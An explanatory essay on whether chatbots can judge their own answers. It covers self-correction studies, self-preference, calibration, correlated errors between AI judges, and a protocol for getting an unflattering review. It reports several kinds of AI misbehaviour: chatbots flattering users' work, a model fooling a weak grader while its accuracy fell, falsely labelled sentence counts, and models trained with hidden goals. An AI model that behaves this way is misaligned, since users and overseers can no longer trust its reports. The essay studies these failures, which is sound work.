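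Zhang tested 29 open models. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning, so the 2023 result still holds in some cases but not all. Zhang also gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider their answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and more forceful instructions to switch answers spoiled more additional right answers than they corrected additional wrong ones.

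Revising only some answers can work better than revising all of them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on the reading questions at first and 72.3% when it revised everything, but 86.0% when a separate program chose which answers to revise, using information such as the model's confidence in its first answer. Zhang calls these results exploratory, and the same approach failed badly on causal reasoning, where one coding model rose from 56.1% to 83.7% by revising everything but gained nothing when the program chose which answers to revise.

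Developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to check and correct their own answers. Many current chatbots do this in their working, before the user sees anything. That should improve the final answers, but asking "are you sure?" may then catch fewer errors, because the model has already had a chance to correct the easier ones. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, cites related work in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did, because the stronger models' remaining errors were harder to fix.

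### From an internal signal to a correction

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again, judged whether that answer was correct, and then gave a second answer. The researchers turned off the randomness in its replies so that it couldn't improve by randomly drawing a different answer.

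Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the selective judge in the earlier examples (d′ of 1.67 versus 1.53), but its threshold was even more lenient than the flattering chatbot's (−1.34 versus −1.24).

The later stages lost more of the errors. Going by the published rates, out of every 100 wrong answers:

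- Gemma flagged about 32 as wrong and changed 31 of those.
- It accepted the other 68 but changed about 18 of them anyway.
- Of the 49 or so answers that it changed, about 16 became right.

Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma could often detect a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one.

Kumaran and colleagues also measured Gemma's internal activity at the line break after its answer, before the model had read the request to check it. They fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict from this activity which wrong answers Gemma would later flag. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.96. The best prediction from outward signs, including stated confidence, scored 0.72. Much of Gemma's judgement of its answer was therefore settled before the request arrived, which may be one reason the wording of such requests often makes so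 little difference.

The internal activity also helped cause the verdict. When the researchers scrambled the model's representation of its answer, the model lost almost all its ability to spot errors. Restoring only the activity at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability.

Predicting which corrections would succeed was much harder. Stated confidence scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, and the probe scored 0.61. So the network held a little information about whether it could fix an error, but its stated confidence didn't reflect that information.

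An internal signal can also be misleading. A model's beliefs are usually right, so a probe trained to detect correct answers may instead detect what the model believes. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by collecting right answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong ones that it confidently accepted, using four models with up to 14 billion parameters and questions on mathematics and film trivia. Lu trained a probe on right and wrong answers in one subject and tested it on the conflicting cases in the other. In all eight comparisons, the probe tended to rate the accepted wrong answers above the rejected right ones, even though Lu had given it no information about what the model believed.

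The part of the signal that carried over between subjects followed what the model believed. The result doesn't rule out a truth signal that works within a single subject. It also doesn't show how common confident conflicts are, because Lu selected only those cases. But if a model has learned a false date for the Montreal Convention, its internal activity will probably look much as it does when the model is right.

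### Why a model accepts its own errors

A model that accepts its own wrong answers might accept wrong answers from any source. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models, which answered questions about medical images and then judged their answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them.

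Jin and colleagues found that every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was its own, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each wrong answer was. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, depending on the model. A model that accepts half of the comparable errors made by others would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

This is a form of self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own output above comparable output from elsewhere. A model may do this because it rates its own style more highly, or because it makes the same mistake twice. Jin and colleagues tested the second explanation by having the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer had been wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. The models had no earlier text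 to favour, so a shared mistake probably explains much of the effect here. A model can therefore repeat its mistake even in a fresh chat.

Cacioli found something similar in three small models answering trivia questions. In most conditions, the models gave their own wrong answers at least as much probability as the right answers, yet they could easily distinguish the right answers from randomly chosen wrong ones. A model's own errors are harder for it to detect because they are wrong answers to which it gave enough probability to write them.

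Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model answers the question again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers conflict, it writes a neutral question about the detail in the image that would settle which is right. A fresh copy of the model answers that question from the image without seeing either earlier answer, and its response decides the verdict on the original answer. With this method, the models accepted 39.5% of wrong answers. Some of the change came from the models being stricter, but balanced accuracy also rose, from about 55.5% to 61.2%.

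They then let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. With ordinary self-checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the models, and at most 5.9% were corrected. With the narrower check, accuracy finished at 41.3%, so the method prevented the decline but produced no real improvement.

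These figures are probably worse than a user of a leading chatbot would see. The models were small, and in a separate comparison they accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more wrong answers on medical images than on general ones.

### Whether a missed error means the model can't judge

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, so a chatbot that has made an error may still be able to catch it. Solving x³ + 2x = 33 takes some thought, but x = 3 is easy to check because 27 + 6 = 33. A model that wrote x = 4 by mistake can find the error by substituting 4 and getting 72. Kadavath and colleagues' results suggested that checking improved faster than answering as models grew. But many questions have no such shortcut. To check what a medical image shows, a model has to read the image again, which is the step that went wrong the first time.

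Fixing an error and judging one are related but different abilities. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, such as changing a database command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve each faulty answer, with and without a hint about the error. Then they had it judge a smaller model's two attempts to fix the same answer, only one of which had removed the error.

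Gemini preferred the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault without a hint, and 72.2% when it needed one. Its judgement was weaker on faults it couldn't fix alone, but still useful.

A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse on Gemini 3 Flash's own attempts. When only the attempt with a hint had removed the planted error, it chose that attempt 54.6% of the time. On feedback from real conversations, the figure was 34%, although the labels there were much less reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges could favour general style changes over the actual fix.

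So self-assessment can be better than chance and still miss the errors that matter to the user. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma said "yes" to 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.68 = 1.44, which raises the chance that an answer is right from 75.5% to about 82%. A "no" lowers it to about 16%, which makes it strong evidence of an error, at least when the question is as neutral as in the experiment and the model isn't giving way to a doubtful user. After a "yes", almost one answer in five is still wrong, and a user who asked because they couldn't check the answer may well miss these errors too.

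### What a stated percentage is worth

Asking a chatbot for a percentage instead of a yes or no lets it show doubt that a plain "yes" would hide, but whether the number is reliable depends largely on training.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so training on these scores teaches it to guess every time. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports that, in its work on hallucinations, the company found datasets that reward a confident guess over an honest admission of uncertainty. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

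Scoring only the answer also gives a model no reason to state an accurate percentage. A developer can supply one by penalising the squared gap between the stated confidence, s, and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, then:

expected penalty = p × (1 − s)² + (1 − p) × s²

This is smallest when s = p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. *Position* (2026) proposes training models with such a rule, and cites studies in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Lee cites other work that attributes poor calibration to reinforcement learning. Lee also found that models trained to imitate example answers tended to keep their confidence calibrated.

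Three studies from late 2026 tested leading models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had them read values off charts. Lee gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which writer was 17, which 28 and which 45. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated its chance for each, then tried to settle them.

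| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Charts | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Writers' ages | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Charts | 89% | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Writers' ages | 67% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Charts | 98% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Writers' ages | 88% | 23% |

Confidence of 98% went with 97% accuracy in one model and 84% in another. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on both of its tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly on two tasks, while the Ultra version was far too confident about the conjectures. A user who learns how much to discount a model's confidence on one task therefore can't rely on the same discount for another task.

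Even if a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average, it may not indicate whether a particular answer is right. In five of the six models Lee tested, confidence was unrelated to being right or was higher for wrong answers. Lee used only three texts, chosen because the youngest writer sounded the oldest, so the study shows that confidence can fail this way, but not how often. Sánchez reports that in a harder test on financial documents, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

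Lee also told the models the right ages and asked them to explain their choices. One model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. That same model had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models when it had no information about where the texts came from. Even if a chatbot explains its mistake insightfully after hearing the answer, that doesn't show that it could have caught the mistake beforehand.

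The conjectures are the best case for asking a model for a probability. Khaitan and colleagues had 87 left after removing problems that turned out to be unclear or already solved. The model's forecasts implied it would settle about 54 of them, but it settled nine, with proofs checked by computer. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored better under the squared penalty. Part of the gap probably arose because the model chose the problems with its highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates.

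The model's ranking was still useful. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The ranking would have helped a mathematician decide where to start, but the percentages would have been badly misleading. The model made these forecasts before doing the work, so they don't show how well it would judge a finished proof.

Asking a model to be cautious may not improve its confidence estimates. Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The two versions were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and differed mainly in their threshold. In the same study, a system prompt asking for caution made two small models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions, but it barely changed their thresholds and made them slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli measured confidence from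 the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, so the percentages a model states might behave differently.

Asking again in the same conversation may not add much either. In *Not One Belief* (2026), changes in stated confidence came mostly from a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and followed the number of turns in the conversation instead of the evidence. P(True) still ranked right answers well, but it barely changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats a stated percentage as one noisy observation, which seems about right.

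### Training a model to report its own faults

Sometimes a model has information that its answer is faulty but doesn't report it. Training can address this more directly than a prompt can. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, reports whether the answer followed each one, and describes any doubts.

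During training, the main answer is scored for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the answer's score. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that lets the model collect a reward for reporting itself while keeping whatever it gained by misbehaving.

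In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even where the count was wrong. It wrote in its confession that it had broken the rule.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's wording, this appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, for example, that share would be 8.8%.

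In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool. The model got better at fooling it with its main answers, even as their true accuracy fell. The model's confessions became more accurate, although the same grader scored them. OpenAI suggests that an honest account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one. It describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

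*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes similar training by other researchers, in which models learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and then also admitted to hidden goals that researchers had given them. The paper's own method puts the part of the model that reports honestly in a removable set of extra weights. These weights are off while the model writes its main answer, so training them can't make that answer worse.

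Almost all the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. The training made the model more willing to report the faults it could recognise, but there is little sign that it helped the model recognise more of them. A user can imitate the format by asking a chatbot to list every instruction and say whether its reply followed each one. This may well turn up a requirement the chatbot skipped, but it can't reproduce the training that rewarded honest answers to such requests. A model that takes an invented court case to be real also won't report it as a mistake.

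## Second opinions, and a judge that vouches for itself

If a chatbot can't see its own mistake, another chatbot might, and many people paste an answer from one into another to find out. In §265 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein shows how a check like this can fail. Someone who is unsure of a train time checks it by picturing the timetable from memory. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Every copy carries the same story whether it is true or false, so the second copy is no evidence that the first is right.

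A chatbot from a different company may not give an independent second opinion, because developers train their chatbots with similar methods and much of the same text. Similarly, two newspapers often print the same agency report, so a different paper is a better check only if its reporters looked into the story themselves.

### What a second approval adds

Two judges make independent errors if a mistake by one gives no clue to whether the other has made it too. For unsound work, this means that

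P(both approve | unsound) = P(first approves | unsound) × P(second approves | unsound)

and the same has to hold for sound work. Independent judges can still agree most of the time, since two good judges will both approve most sound work.

If two judges each approve 80% of sound work and 30% of unsound work, one approval has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If their errors are independent, both approve 64% of sound work and 9% of unsound work, a ratio of 7.1. If the second judge instead copies the first judge half the time and otherwise judges for itself, both approve 0.80 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 72% of sound work and 0.30 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 19.5% of unsound work, and the ratio falls to 3.7.

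| The second judge | Ratio for two approvals | Factor against, for two rejections | A 50% chance becomes, after two approvals | Judges split on unsound work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.1 | 12.3 | 88% | 42% of the time |
| Copies half the time | 3.7 | 5.0 | 79% | 21% of the time |
| Always copies | 2.7 | 3.5 | 73% | never |

If the second judge always copies the first, two approvals are no stronger evidence than one. A user who doesn't know about the copying will multiply 2.7 by 2.7 and be far too confident.

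Copying makes disagreements between these judges rarer but doesn't change what they mean. When one judge approves and the other rejects, the ratio is about 0.76 in both of the first two rows, so the user learns almost nothing about the work except that it needs a closer look.

Real models don't copy each other's verdicts, but the same things can mislead them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers this. If the judges wrongly approve shares F₁ and F₂ of unsound work, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

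share of unsound work that both approve = F₁F₂ + ρ × √(F₁(1 − F₁)) × √(F₂(1 − F₂))

The judge that copies half the time has a ρ of 0.5, and the formula gives the same 19.5%.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

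A plausible reason is that good models make few careless errors, and many of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong about the same item in the first place, which is what matters for a yes-or-no verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that for nine models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

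effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on. Unanimity was still evidence that an answer was right, since a majority vote scored only 72.0% overall. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most.

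The best single judge can match or beat a panel's vote. In Kohli's main test the best judge scored 71.8%, about the same as the panel, and on a second set of sentences it beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check labels for online shops, found that the panel beat every individual judge, even though it was worth only about 2.6 votes. Voting also makes more sense when you don't know which model is best, because finding out takes a set of questions with known answers.

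A second opinion from a person may be more independent than one from another chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of models may also fail to show how often the whole group is wrong together. If three judges are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, all three could be wrong together in a quarter of cases or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and tests it on 67 models. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have got any of those 17 right. That is 5.2% of the problems, whereas an estimate from the pairwise correlations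 was about 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number.

### Choosing the second judge

The largest comparison of same-model and cross-model checking is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and factual questions. Each model solved problems and also judged solutions, which came from itself, from other models in its family (such as Llama 3 or Qwen3), or from other families. The researchers measured what they call verifier gain:

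verifier gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

This is roughly the improvement a user would get by asking for new answers until the judge approved one. It was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Judges were also more likely to approve a wrong solution the more it resembled their own solutions.

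Part of the difference in gain may arise because strong models have fewer wrong answers to filter out. Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, 73% of the approved answers will be right, a gain of 23 points. If 95% are right, the same judge can add only three points. Strong models have also often checked their answers already. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, and Llama 3 models in only 1% or 2%. This arithmetic doesn't explain the extra approvals of wrong answers, though, which fit the finding by Jin and colleagues that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

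Choosing a second judge from a different model family seems to matter much less when neither model wrote the work. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge ready-made claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 on average, against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9%, against 9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model and a Gemma model, which come from different companies, made more similar errors (0.78, where 1 is identical) than two Qwen models of different sizes (0.52).

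So a chatbot from another company is probably most useful for checking something the first chatbot wrote. For a user's own essay, the second judge's accuracy may matter more than who made it. If the first judge wrongly approves 30% of unsound work, adding a related judge with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the first's, leaves 16.6% of unsound work approved by both. Adding an unrelated judge with a lower correlation of 0.26, but which wrongly approves 40%, is worse because it leaves 17.8%.

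*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) has the same difficulty separating the effect of a different reviewer from the effect of a better one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the small difference could be chance, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify the records of the Claude reviews against raw output.

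Even a check by the same model can help if it looks at something new. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), the model can focus on one claim, compare several attempts that disagree, or look up a source it ignored when writing.

### A protocol for a fresh verdict

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, by eggsyntax, gives the best-known instructions for getting an unflattering opinion on a theory. It is for people who have developed an idea in long conversations with a chatbot that calls the idea important.

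The user starts with a leading model they have never discussed the idea with. Ideally they open a new account; otherwise they turn off memory, custom instructions and all other personalisation. This keeps the earlier praise and any stored information about the user out of the context. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated the same code as more correct in the conversation where they had written it than in a new one. Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

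How much a fresh chat improves a review is less certain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) gave each review a single score combining how many planted errors it found with how many of its complaints were correct. Reviews in a fresh chat scored 28.6%, clearly better than a repeated review in the original chat (21.7%) but not clearly better than a first review there (27.1%). A fresh chat also can't remove a falsehood that the model learned in training.

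Next, the user gives the chatbot a document with the main claims and evidence, along with a prompt that doesn't say who wrote it. The prompt calls the document "the attached project" and asks the chatbot to finish with an email to the author, which implies that the author is someone else. eggsyntax's reason is that chatbots often validate work that users present as their own. This wording removes the most obvious clue to what the user hopes to hear, although a document full of phrases like "my revolutionary framework" would restore that clue.

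The questions allow for more than one answer. The chatbot has to assess how scientifically valid and how novel the project is, whether it is science, art or something else, and whether the mathematics is correct. The prompt then mentions that some people are doing interesting research with chatbots while others only believe they are, and asks which is the case here. It also tells the chatbot to consider several hypotheses and give each a probability. This avoids the leading question "Is this a breakthrough?", but the prompt isn't neutral. It opens with a request for a "careful critical analysis", and mentioning people who have fooled themselves could make the chatbot stricter with good projects as well as bad ones.

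The user also decides beforehand how much weight to give the answer, to guard against explaining away a bad review. The user then turns the idea into a testable prediction, registers it publicly and runs an experiment, a step eggsyntax considers more important than the chatbot's opinion.

One commenter tried the prompt on their own draft essay, a self-described crank-flavoured piece claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, ChatGPT was somewhat more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the commenter's own opinion. eggsyntax replied that the prompt was imperfect, and in another thread planned to stop recommending Gemini because it was too sycophantic even with the prompt. A single essay is weak evidence, but the protocol can clearly be no more reliable than the model it is used on. These models are more than a year old.

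Another commenter gave a chatbot a prompt telling it to filter out spam from cranks, and it classified a long AI-written text as the work of a crank. That verdict may well have been right, but the commenter didn't report testing the prompt on a sound theory. eggsyntax doesn't give approval rates for good and bad projects either, so we don't know how reliable the protocol's verdicts are.

A third commenter objected to deciding in advance how much weight to give the chatbot's verdict, and preferred to engage with its arguments, since a criticism might show how to improve the idea or the chatbot might have misunderstood it. In reply, eggsyntax said that people in this situation have already had plenty of feedback on details but lack a judgement of the whole, and that without a prior commitment they will easily dismiss an unwelcome one. The two positions are compatible, because a user can fix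 the weight of the overall verdict and still act on any specific objection they can check.

The same commenter suggested asking four chatbots instead of one. This would help a little, since at the correlation Kohli found, four opinions are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. A better suggestion was to replace "Is this novel?", which a chatbot can answer yes to for any idea, with a request to search for earlier work on the same idea. The search may turn up a paper that the user can read. eggsyntax agreed with much of this but considered it outside the post's narrow purpose.

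Charlie Steiner objected to the experimental step. He wrote that scientists also do valuable work without a hypothesis or an experiment, for example by building equipment or explaining existing results, and that the guide could sound like a set of requirements designed to keep outsiders out. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but feared that readers who had been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. That judgement about the audience has a drawback, since some people with unusual but sound ideas will read the guide too.

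### Asking the judge about itself

A user may want to know whether the new prompt has worked, and asking the chatbot seems the easiest way to find out. When the user asks, "With these instructions, are you now judging my work objectively?", the chatbot says yes.

This is a case of epistemic circularity, which means arguing that a source is reliable by relying on that same source. The philosopher William Alston introduced the term in his paper "Epistemic Circularity" (1986). He distinguished it from ordinary circular reasoning, where the conclusion is already one of the premises. Someone who argues that eyesight is reliable because it has been right many times doesn't use that conclusion as a premise, but they relied on their eyes to establish that it was right each time.

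The chatbot's "yes" is weak evidence because a chatbot that had become objective and one that still flatters might both say it. The flattering one may even be more likely to, because the user wants to hear it. If an objective chatbot said yes 70% of the time and otherwise said it couldn't tell, while a flattering one said yes 95% of the time, the ratio of the first percentage to the second would be 0.74, and the "yes" would count slightly against the prompt having worked.

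A more careful user might not settle for the chatbot's word and might try to build up a record of its verdicts. Jonathan Vogel described the trap in this in "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000). A driver trusts her fuel gauge without ever having checked it. Each time she looks at it, she notes what it reads, concludes that the tank holds that much, and counts the reading as correct. After many readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. With a chatbot, it goes like this:

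1. With the new prompt, the chatbot said that essay 1 was flawed.
2. Essay 1 is flawed. (The user believes this because the chatbot said so.)
3. So the chatbot was right about essay 1.
4. The same reasoning shows that it was right about essays 2 to 20.
5. So the chatbot, with the new prompt, is a reliable judge.

The first premise is true, since the user can read the reply. The third follows from the first two. The fifth is an ordinary generalisation from 20 cases. Any error must be in the second premise or in using it to test the chatbot.

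Vogel's example is an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a process that is in fact reliable. If the gauge works, the theory implies that the driver knows how much fuel she has each time she reads it, although she has never tested it. She also knows what the gauge reads, so she seems entitled to compare the two and conclude that it is accurate, even though nothing she has done could have revealed a broken gauge.

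Stewart Cohen, in "Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge" (2002), argued that the problem affects not just reliabilism but any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable. One way to avoid the problem is to require them to know first that the source is reliable, which blocks the second premise. But they would have to learn this from another source, and know that it is reliable too, so it is hard to see how anyone could begin.

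Alston was more tolerant of such arguments. He held that even a circular argument can justify people in trusting a source, if the source really is reliable and they can have justified beliefs from it without first justifying its reliability. But in later work he admitted that this settles little, since a believer in crystal balls could also say that if the ball is reliable, its own record shows that it is.

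A chatbot user doesn't have to resolve this debate. The procedure gives 20 out of 20 both to a reliable chatbot and to one that picks its verdicts at random, because it checks each verdict only against that same verdict. A perfect score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence that the chatbot is reliable. Schwartz made a shorter version of the same mistake if he was at all reassured when ChatGPT said it had double-checked *Varghese*.

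### People can't certify themselves either

A fair objection is that people can't prove their own sight, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them. Alston himself argued that every good argument for the reliability of the senses relies on the senses somewhere. If people may trust their eyes without independent proof, it seems unfair to demand it from a chatbot.

The comparison is sound up to a point, but at most it shows that people may start out trusting a source without proof. The chatbot's "yes" is still only its opinion of itself, which isn't proof. If a witness says "My memory is excellent, I remember being right every time", courts don't treat that as corroboration.

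People also have reasons to doubt chatbots that don't apply to their own eyes. In experiments, chatbots have approved wrong answers and changed their verdicts to suit the user's hopes. Someone with a specific reason to distrust a source can't remove that doubt by asking the same source. For example, a driver who has heard that her model of car has faulty fuel gauges can't find out whether hers works just by looking at it again.

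Finally, people can't check all of their faculties at once without relying on some of them, but they can easily check a chatbot against something else. The driver can check the fuel gauge by filling the tank and seeing how much goes in. A user can look up the court case, run the program or compare the verdicts with an answer key. They still have to trust their eyes when they read the key, so this doesn't settle whether human faculties are reliable, but it can show the user whether the chatbot was right.

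### Contradictions count, whoever makes them

A source can't confirm its own reliability by saying so, but it can disprove its reliability by contradicting itself. If a chatbot says in one chat that a proof is valid and in another that the same proof is invalid, at least one verdict is wrong. The user can draw this conclusion by logic alone, without trusting the chatbot.

Gorbett and colleagues extended this to two judges. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and asked the models about each separately. A model that accepts both claims has made an error, and two models that accept the same pair share that error. Counting these cases doesn't require knowing the right answer.

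The count is only a minimum. In an example from their paper, two judges see 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, and the contradiction exposes the error. In the other four, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks just like a confident correct answer. When the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the set of claims. The models answered without reasoning step by step, so current chatbots would probably do better on such simple claims.

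Consistency is therefore some evidence of reliability, but usually not much. If unreliable judges contradicted themselves on one pair in five and reliable judges never did, a single consistent pair would favour reliability by a ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a judge trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, whatever its error rate. Adding "be consistent" to the prompt could similarly remove the contradictions that reveal errors without making the judge more accurate.

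Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models from the GPT-4.1 family answered each question 50 times. Answers that a model gave more consistently were more often right in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set. But when the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. On these questions, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate. Both models date from 2025, so the error rate is out of date, but a newer model could also give the same wrong answer consistently.

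### A record marked by someone else

The bootstrapping argument becomes a good one if the user tests the chatbot on essays whose quality they know without its help. For example, they might take 20 essays and plant serious flaws in ten of them. They can then check the chatbot's verdicts against what they know and find out if any are wrong. A score of 18 out of 20 is evidence that the chatbot judges these essays well, because a bad judge would have scored about ten.

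Such a record could also show whether the chatbot's opinion of itself is informative. A user could try many prompts, score the verdicts each one produces, and check whether the chatbot answers yes to "Are you objective?" more often under the prompts that score well. If it did, its "yes" would be evidence, but the user would already have the scores and would hardly need to ask.

The answer key must not come from another chatbot, because the check would still be circular. Kim and colleagues tested using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The marking model gave too much credit to less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, and too little to more accurate ones, because it couldn't recognise right answers to questions it had got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against real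 answers.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) illustrates how misleading such a key can be. Three models read 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring sessions and classified where the students went wrong. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78, which researchers conventionally call substantial. They agreed with the considered judgement of human raters at only 0.52 to 0.60. Someone who used one model's answers to mark another's would have reported the higher figure.

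A user who relies on two chatbots has to record how many flawed essays both approve. Their separate error rates are not enough, because if each wrongly approves 30% of flawed essays, the share that both approve could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. Out of 40 flawed essays, both would approve about four if their errors were independent, and 12 if one always copied the other's verdict.

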